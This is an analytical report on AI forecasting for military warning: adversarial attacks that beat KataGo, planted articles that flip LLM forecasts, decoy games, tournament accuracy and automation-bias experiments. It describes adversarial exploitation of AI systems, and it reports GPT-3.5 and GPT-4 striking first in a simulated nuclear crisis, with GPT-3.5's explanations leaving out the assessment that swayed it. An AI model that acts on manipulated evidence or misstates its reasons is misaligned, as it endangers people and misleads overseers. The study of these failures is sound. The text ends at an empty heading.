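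Genuine news can also mislead a forecaster if it comes mostly from one side. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined 111 prediction-market questions related to Ukraine. Forecasts about territory that used English-language news as context were systematically biased, and wrong 64–72% of the time. A model with prior knowledge of the outcomes had the same error rate, which suggests the problem lay mainly in the articles. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced the bias but only partly improved accuracy. More articles of the same kind would not have supplied the information they all left out.

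### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

In Go, both players see the whole board, so nobody can fake or hide a stone. An opponent can mislead a Go program only by playing in a way it doesn't predict. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed how well this could work against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had access to the network's output for any position but not to its internal workings. It trained first against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as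 it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after using only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It tricked KataGo into passing at a moment when the game would end with the adversary ahead. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It also beat KataGo without the new rule:

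| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (already superhuman) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. But the adversary was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

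KataGo's forecasts gave almost no warning. In the games it lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, reports that the estimate was still high many moves after KataGo's position had become hopeless. KataGo had learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, where its errors were much smaller and it would not normally have faced this style of play.

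KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used a little search. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a version that used 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries:

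- Further training on attack positions stopped the old adversary completely, but retraining the adversary brought its win rate from 0% back to 92%. Another adversary found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gave away two stones.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary still won up to 90% of games, and 42% when the program searched much further ahead.
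- A program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

Defending against a fixed attack took few resources, but each defence failed against new attacks. Most of these were variations on the ring attack, and people found them no harder to handle than the original.

Three lessons carry over to forecasting. An excellent average record does not show how a system will perform when an opponent chooses the cases. The system's confidence may stay high even when an opponent has caused it to make an error. A fix that stops the last deception should be tested against people who are free to invent another.

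The win rates against KataGo do not apply to military forecasting. The adversary could practise against an exact copy of KataGo and learn the result of every game immediately. A government planning an attack has few chances to practise and usually cannot query the other side's warning system. Without a copy of the target, the adversary did much worse, winning only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other programs it had never played. Odd behaviour is also riskier in war, since troops who move strangely to confuse a model may end up badly placed to fight. And officers who doubt a forecast can look for other evidence, whereas KataGo already had complete information about the game.

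### How far to follow a forecast when the opponent is watching

Decoys meant to cause needless alerts work only if someone responds to them. The more reliably the officer follows the alarm, the more an opponent gains by faking one, so how much the officer should rely on the alarm depends partly on how much the opponent thinks the officer relies on it.

A small game shows how this works. The officer has the original sensor, and attacks come on one day in 1,000. A needless alert costs her 1 and a missed attack 50, so her threshold for acting is again about 2%. A decoy costs the opponent 1 and a needless alert is worth 4 to him, measured on his own scale. The game makes five assumptions:

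- The frequency of attacks does not depend on what the officer does.
- Every decoy sets off the alarm, and she can't tell it from a real attack.
- The opponent can stage decoys on at most 5% of the days without an attack.
- Both sides know all these numbers, but neither sees the other's choice in advance.
- The opponent wants only to cause needless alerts.

Decoys pay if she acts on more than about 25% of alarms. The table gives her total cost over 100,000 days.

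| What the opponent believes | What he does | Her cost if she acts on every alarm | Her cost if she ignores every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She acts on fewer than 25% of alarms | Stages no decoys | 1,249 | 5,000 |
| She acts on more than 25% of alarms | Stages decoys on 5% of days without an attack | 6,194 | 5,000 |

She should act on every alarm if he thinks she ignores most of them, and ignore them if he thinks she follows them. Neither policy will last once he finds out what she is doing. In the only stable outcome (the Nash equilibrium), she acts on about 25% of alarms, chosen at random, and he stages decoys on about 3.8% of the days without an attack. The chance of an attack after an alarm then equals her threshold, and her cost is 5,000, the same as without a sensor.

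She can do better if she can commit to a policy and make him believe it. If she acts on slightly fewer than 25% of alarms, decoys are no longer worth their cost to him, and her own cost falls to about 4,060. A better solution is to make her response less valuable to him. If her first step after an alarm were so cheap and undisruptive that provoking it was worth less to him than the cost of a decoy, she could take that step every time. She could also choose which alarms to act on by using evidence he can't fake.

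The last assumption is the most doubtful. An opponent who plans a real attack may stage decoys even when she ignores them, because he wants her to ignore the real attack as well. The first assumption is also optimistic, because an opponent who learns that she ignores most alarms may attack more often.

### Warnings that prevent the attack

An opponent's reaction to a warning can make a good forecast look bad, even when he is not trying to deceive anyone. The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma* gives a hypothetical case in which officials receive a tip about a planned terrorist attack on a concert, they tighten security, and no attack follows. The tip may have been false, or the extra security may have made the terrorists give up.

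The same problem can corrupt a forecasting record. Suppose the system at the forward base gives an 80% chance of attack on ten days, and the enemy plans to attack on eight of them. The base visibly goes on alert all ten times, and the enemy calls off seven of the eight attacks. The record shows one attack after ten warnings. Someone who recalibrated the system from this record would read "80%" as "10%", which is below the officer's 20% threshold for sheltering. If the officer then stopped responding, the attacks would go ahead and the 80% forecasts would look right again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists both dangers: self-negating predictions lead models to underestimate risk, and repeated retraining can make their predictions oscillate.

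Prediction markets can have a similar problem. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that when a market gives one outcome an 85% chance and the other happens, the published number may have mobilised the side that was behind, though it is tempting to blame the forecast. But people can also excuse any bad forecast by saying that the warning worked. A system that raises too many alarms would produce the same record of ten warnings and one attack. To tell whether the warnings prevented attacks, the officer needs evidence of what the enemy intended, such as captured orders or units that moved forward and then turned back.

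In an extreme case, no single probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

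In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions affect events, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable. Both can be true if accuracy means that forecasts match outcomes on average over many cases. A forecaster who switched at random between a 49% and a 51% chance of many infections would see many infections about half the time. The forecasts would be right on average but useless to the officials.

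The better solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, the chance of many infections is 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and both forecasts can be correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that a prediction affects the outcome only through the response, so conditioning on the response removes the effect. The officer would ask for the probability of an attack if the base goes on alert and the probability if it does not. She could then see how much the alert was expected to deter the enemy, and later compare the outcome with the forecast for the choice she made.

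However, she can check only one of the two forecasts each day. If she always goes on alert when the danger seems high, she will never learn whether the forecasts for staying off alert were right in the cases that matter most. The method also assumes that the enemy reacts to the alert and not to the forecast. If a source inside the base tells him the forecast, he may change his plans before she acts.

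## How accurate machine forecasts of political and military events are

When nobody has tampered with the evidence, the best language-model systems now forecast political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters. In 2024 they were clearly worse. The comparison covers public questions whose answers mostly become known within weeks or months, which are very different from the question of whether an attack will come within the hour.

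### How a language-model forecaster works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes Bridgewater's system in enough detail to show what each stage adds. Given a yes/no question, the system starts ten agents, each a copy of a language model that can run searches. Each agent reads what it finds, decides what to look up next and eventually states a probability. The agents work separately because a single run is unreliable. It may miss an important article or rely on the wrong base rate, and a language model's answers vary partly at random.

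A supervisor agent then reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If the supervisor is highly confident that the average of the ten should change, the system uses the supervisor's forecast. Otherwise it uses the average.

The last stage is a statistical correction called Platt scaling. Language models' forecasts tend to be too cautious, such as 60% when 85% would be right, so the system moves every forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power √3, about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which become about 4.3 to 1, or 81%. A forecast of 95% becomes 99.4%. This helps on average, but it makes a forecast worse when caution was justified, for example because an opponent had staged some of the evidence.

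On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single run of the system had a Brier score of about 0.12 (lower is better). Averaging ten runs lowered the score to 0.114. Adding a supervisor, a language model that read the ten forecasts, searched for more information and wrote its own forecast, lowered it to 0.1125, and the full system scored 0.1076. The supervisor improved on the average only because it could search. Without search it scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because language models give too much weight to outliers.

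Searching the news improved forecasts most on current events. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the crowd's probability. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without it (lower is better). Its score without search was worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time. Because the forecasts depend heavily on what the system reads, planted articles can do a lot of damage.

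### Results against experts and markets

The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

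The table gives Brier scores from Alur and colleagues. The 76 questions in the middle column are a subset of the 498.

| | ForecastBench, all 498 questions | ForecastBench, 76 market questions | Heavily traded markets, 1,610 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.111 | 0.074 | no data |
| General public (median) | 0.145 | 0.104 | no data |
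| Market price | no data | 0.097 | 0.111 |

The system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. To check whether the statistical correction had given the system an unfair advantage, Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that worked best for them. The system was still slightly ahead.

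The system did less well against the heavily traded markets, which covered politics, economics and technology. The market price was more accurate, but the best combination of the two gave the system's forecast about a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone. The forecast evidently contained some information that the price did not. A decision-maker who already has a good market price could therefore gain from consulting a less accurate machine.

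The researchers ran the ForecastBench test after many of the events had happened, which weakens the result because searches could reveal the answers. Suppose a forecaster must say in July whether Alphabet's shares will reach $190 by December. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return a page that was updated later and gives the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information this way. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had several suspicious results, the score got worse by less than 0.001. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes the study as the most careful attempt to show parity with superforecasters, but still not rigorous enough to rule out leakage or chance. The test on open markets had no leakage, because nobody yet knew the answers. The system scored 0.100 there and the market 0.111,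 but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference.

### The 2026 tournaments

Later results come from contests in which the systems forecast events that had not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of these, ForecastBench. Its earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

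ForecastBench has two types of question. A computer generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. Machines matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named team to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

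However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares them with current systems by statistical extrapolation, and admits that this method grows less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with a fixed set of past human forecasts. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

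The market questions are also easier than they look, because entrants can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared each entrant with a forecaster who copied that price. As of 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, the analysis found that none had demonstrably done better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how a system would do where no market exists, as with most military warnings. Alur and colleagues found that, without the price, their system's score on the market questions worsened from 0.075 to 0.085.

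Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In four contests from 2024 to mid-2025, the bots lost by between 8.9 and 20.0 points a question. In spring 2026, they lost by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37.

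*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap then shrank to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Most bots were much worse than the top ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so the best systems' results are no reason to trust an arbitrary one.

The first outright win for a machine came in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times, bots finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants on 5 September 2026, and people finished third and fourth. Entrants forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours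 for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

Hindustan Times gives the finishing order but no scores, so the winning margin is unclear. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest lasted only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the startups, calls such tournament successes "exhibition results". But he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

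These results are a good reason to use the best systems on ordinary political and economic questions. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A machine can also read far more than a person can in the same time. For one Metaculus Cup question, an agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. Most officials who need a forecast have no access to superforecasters, so their realistic alternative to a machine is their own judgement or a colleague's.

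### Revising a forecast when news arrives

A warning officer needs forecasts that change by the right amount when new information arrives. Suppose the probability of an attack is 30%, and a report comes in that is three times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one is not. The forecast should rise to 56%. A system that raised it only to 35% would be treating the report as only about 1.26 times as likely to appear when an attack is coming.

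Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found this kind of under-reaction. In each of 1,613 cases pairing a Metaculus question with a dated news item, they asked a model for a forecast, gave it the news and asked again. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's. The models often changed their forecasts in the right direction but generally by too little, and sometimes they changed them in the wrong direction.

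This result may not apply directly to the tournament systems. The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and could not search. They stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a change of a few points. Yuan and colleagues also measured confidence from the models' internal word probabilities, but that did not work clearly better. The benchmark is also imperfect. The researchers chose each news item because it resembled a comment on the question, so the crowd may have been reacting to something else. If so, a smaller change by the model may have been reasonable.

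The experiments with planted news found the opposite problem in other models, which often reversed their forecasts after reading one fabricated article. The two findings are compatible because the fabricated articles were written to fit the question, while Yuan and colleagues used whatever real news their search turned up. A model may respond mainly to how directly a text addresses the question and too little to how strong the evidence is. None of these experiments tested that explanation, but an officer can check a system for this problem by giving it reports of known reliability and seeing whether its forecast changes more in response to the more reliable ones.

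### Does a good record justify trust in a new case?

Good tournament results justify the duty officer's trust in her warning system only if tonight's case resembles the scored ones, no opponent has adapted to the system, the record shows resolution as well as calibration, and it covers enough cases with known outcomes.

The AIA results show that a system's record on one set of questions may not carry over to another. The system beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions but lost to it on the heavily traded markets, although both sets consisted of yes/no questions about public events. A missile warning differs much more from both sets. The heavily traded set excluded markets open for less than a week, while the officer has minutes and relies on sensors that no tournament entrant has seen. The forecasting record would be more relevant to an analyst asking whether recorded clashes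 in a well-reported war will increase next month, because ForecastBench draws some questions from conflict data.

Some useful questions are missing from the record because nobody can score them quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, but nobody will know the answer for 14 years. Machines have also been weaker at conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an attack if a base goes on alert. Making a separate forecast for each response the defender could choose is the best way to handle an enemy who reacts to that choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that machines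 did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts cited in the article expected gradual improvement but thought machines were still behind the top superforecasters.

Tournaments provide very little evidence about how forecasts hold up when an opponent adapts to them, because hardly anyone gains by making the bots wrong about questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until someone trained another program to beat it. An opponent with something at stake may also behave predictably in many minor cases and save his deception for the important one. Even a record of real warnings is evidence that forecasts withstand adaptation only if it includes occasions when the opponent knew about the system and had good reason to fool it.

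Resolution is hard to judge from a published Brier score. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on ForecastBench. If one event in eight happens, a forecaster who says 12.5% every time scores 0.109 with no resolution at all. The share of events that happened on ForecastBench may have been quite different, so this comparison doesn't show that the AIA Forecaster lacks resolution. To interpret its score, the officer needs to know that share or how other forecasters scored on the same questions. The improvement from Platt scaling was entirely in calibration.

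### How many cases are enough

The number of resolved cases matters most for rare events. Suppose the system has forecast a 1% chance on 100 occasions and the event happened once or not at all. That record would be consistent with good calibration, but also with a true rate of 3%. At that rate, the chance of no events in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, and the chance of exactly one is 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹, or about 14.7%. A system that understated the risk threefold would therefore pass this test 19.5% of the time, or about one time in five.

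The duty officer's threshold for alerting the crews is about 2%. If the true rate is 3%, a forecast of 1% leads her to wait when she should alert them.

A record of 100 cases is still useful. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of at most one event would be about 74%, almost four times the chance if the rate were 3%. An officer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 79%. Her probability of an attack falls from 2%, right at the threshold, to about 1.4%, and she should wait. With 300 cases, a true rate of 3% would produce three or fewer events only about 2% of the time, so a count that low would be much stronger evidence against the 3% rate.

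Few tournaments provide that many cases. If a system gives a 1% forecast on one question in ten, collecting 100 such forecasts takes 1,000 questions, about ten times as many as Metaculus used to compare bots with professionals in spring 2026. With only ten such forecasts, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no events even if the true rate were 3%. The cases may also be less independent than they look. Alur and colleagues' 1,610 market questions came from 322 markets, each at five dates, so one surprise could make five forecasts wrong.

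Overall scores can change quickly as results come in. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April. Even a stable overall score would not reveal the error that worries the officer, because two systems could tie in a tournament while one of them badly understated every rare danger. Forecasting 1% when the true rate is 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. The gap between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters was about 0.003, and the researchers could not distinguish even that from chance.

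Collecting a longer record also gives an opponent time to change his methods. At one forecast a day, 300 cases take about ten months. The officer has too few recent cases to check a forecast of 1%, but many of the older ones may describe an enemy who no longer behaves that way. Her own judgement has the same problem, usually with a shorter record and no written probabilities to check.

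## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice: the experiments

An officer could know exactly how accurate a warning system is and still rely on it too much or too little. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly in experiments where people do a task, get advice from an adviser that is sometimes wrong, and can then change their answers.

### Three results that seem to conflict

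In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published *Does automation bias decision-making?*, a study of people on a simulated flight. Those who had a computer aid that was usually but not always right did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and they followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described the opposite mistake in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it had outperformed the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, note that people often show this preference in structured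 tasks.

All three results can be true, because the participants had seen different things and had different alternatives. An officer who has never seen an algorithm fail may well prefer its advice to a stranger's. If it then works for months and checking it is tedious, she may stop checking. If she sees it make an obvious mistake, she may stop using it. The same officer could do all three with the same system in a single year, even if its accuracy never changed.

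Preferring algorithms is also not a bias in itself, because people should give an algorithm more weight than a human adviser if it is more accurate. The experiments show a mistake only when they compare how much people relied on the advice with how much they should have, given its accuracy.

### Why a reliable aid can let more errors through

People tend to miss more of an aid's errors when the aid is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

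This can happen even if people decide sensibly when to check. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 recommendations. Checking one takes her 1 unit of effort and catches 95% of errors, and an error that gets through is as bad as spending 50 units. The table compares two aids.

| | Aid that is wrong 10% of the time | Aid that is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the aid makes | 100 | 10 |
| Average harm that one check prevents | 4.75 | 0.475 |
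| Is a check worth its cost of 1? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 10 |
| Total cost | 1,250 | 500 |

Although the better aid makes a tenth as many errors, twice as many get through because she no longer checks for them. She is still better off with it, but she risks keeping this habit after the aid gets worse. If an opponent finds a trick that raises the aid's error rate to 10% and she still doesn't check, 100 errors get through and her cost rises to 5,000.

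Kahn and colleagues interpret the review as showing that higher accuracy itself makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy, and people have more chances to see an aid fail when its accuracy varies. Either higher accuracy or fewer visible failures could explain the result.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Few of the earlier experiments involved military decisions, and many had small samples from one country. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

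Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback, and then judged ten more. In these test rounds they had ten or seven seconds and could see only some of the aircraft's features. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member" and could change their answer.

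In eight of the nine conditions, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and the advice was either right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn then examined how often participants with different AI backgrounds changed their answers after advice from the algorithm. They measured AI background with an index that combined familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (a two-question quiz) and experience (programming and use of AI applications).

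| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

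The rise and fall in how often people changed their answers is fairly convincing, but it does not show that the most knowledgeable people relied on the advice appropriately. They changed their answers even less often than the least knowledgeable, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to algorithms. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Of their changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, only about half were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

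The percentages at the upper end of the curve are also less certain than they look, because few participants scored that high. About three quarters scored below 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people in the whole survey answered both quiz questions correctly. Participants also weren't assigned to learn about AI, so the curve may reflect other differences between those who had learned about it and those who hadn't.

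The adviser's description also affected whether people took the advice. They changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as having extensive testing and training. When the adviser was described as still being tested, they were more willing to follow the algorithm than the human. This qualifies the finding that people prefer algorithms, because here the preference depended on how competent the human seemed.

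Participants who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice aircraft right did so after about 18% of the algorithm's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. It is sensible for better performers to rely less on an adviser that is equally accurate for everyone. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong whatever they told participants about the algorithm's testing. Someone who trusted the "extensively tested" algorithm was responding reasonably to a misleading description.

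### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the five easier test rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

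| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model that used only rounds with wrong advice and controlled for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

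The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer, but judging by the totals, they seem to have counted the other rounds too. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received the algorithm's advice in about 45% of rounds, which makes about 1,580, close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, compared with 516 in the table.

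If so, the table includes people who agreed with the algorithm from the start. This makes little difference to the comparison for wrong advice. About half the advice was wrong, so 9.0% of all rounds is about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice, and 3.9% is about 8%. Both are close to the adjusted estimates.

Whether all unchanged answers count as rejections makes a large difference for right advice. If they do, someone who correctly answers "enemy", learns that the algorithm agrees and keeps that answer would count as having rejected the advice. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, and half the advice was right, about 200 of the cadets' 229 rejections would have been agreement, as would about 410 of the public's 718. The cadets would then have rejected right advice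 about half the times it contradicted them, and the public about four fifths.

These figures are rough and sensitive to the assumption about practice scores, since the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden information. But they show that the groups could differ greatly despite rates of 44% and 45%. Kahn and colleagues had expected the cadets to be less averse to algorithms but concluded that they were not. The published totals do not support that conclusion, or their conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

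The result for wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is unclear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, as Kahn and colleagues tentatively do, but no one compared trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also differed from the public sample in many other ways. They were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and they attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets may have tried harder, which would also explain their practice scores, although the statistical model adjusted for those scores.

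The public answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The experiment measured how people respond to an AI adviser, which may have changed over those three years because many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes by 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to it.

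The questionnaires did not explain why the cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public. The two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1). Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for group.

Cadets changed their answers more often when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when they were told it had not (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not improve accuracy here because both advisers were equally likely to be wrong.

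The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers and nobody had to notice a danger on their own. This is a serious gap for a missile-warning officer, who has nothing on her screen to check when the system misses an attack. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director emailed. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

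### A false alarm of nuclear attack

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a similar position.

Each participant went through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds, about four seconds per indicator, to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

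One group had only the indicators. A second group also received risk assessments that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data. The assessments were reasonable in all four of these crises. A third group received the same assessments, except in one low-risk crisis, where the assessment was obviously far too high. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest great danger, but both groups with assessments received a forecast of a 67% chance of attack and a recommendation to strike.

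| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI reasonable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI wrong once in the first four crises | 9.1% |

Just four crises made people more than three times as likely to launch a nuclear strike when the indicators gave them little reason to. The percentages are consistent with 3 strikes among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

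The AI's assessment also added no new information, since it came from the same 25 indicators that participants could see. When the AI and a participant disagreed, one of them must have misjudged the indicators. A participant who had seen the AI judge four crises well, and who had only seconds to read each indicator, could reasonably suspect that the mistake was hers.

Following the forecast also made a strike more likely among people who kept their own threshold for striking. Participants tended to strike once their own estimate passed about 61%, so anyone who fully accepted the forecast of 67% would normally have struck. Participants whose AI had been consistently reasonable did raise their estimates. But the forecast came with a recommendation, and the experiment could not separate their effects. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so a trusted analyst might have swayed people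 just as much.

One earlier mistake brought the rate of strikes back to that of people with no AI. The thesis treats this as a success for training, and it may be one, but the experiment tested people only in a crisis where the AI was wrong, so someone who rejected every later warning would have passed. To distinguish better-calibrated reliance from ordinary algorithm aversion, the experiment would also have needed a crisis where the AI was right and the danger was hard to see.

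Most participants (68%) reported no significant expertise relevant to such decisions. Officers might take more care when the consequences are real. They might also trust a system more after years of good performance than participants did after four crises.

In a second experiment, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the place of the participants, with ten runs for each model in each condition. Without an AI assessment, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With an assessment that had been reasonable until then, GPT-3.5 struck in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5's explanation described the indicators as alarming and did not mention the assessment. Both models are far out of date, but newer ones need the same test before anyone uses one language model to check another's warnings.

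### A chatbot that was wrong on purpose

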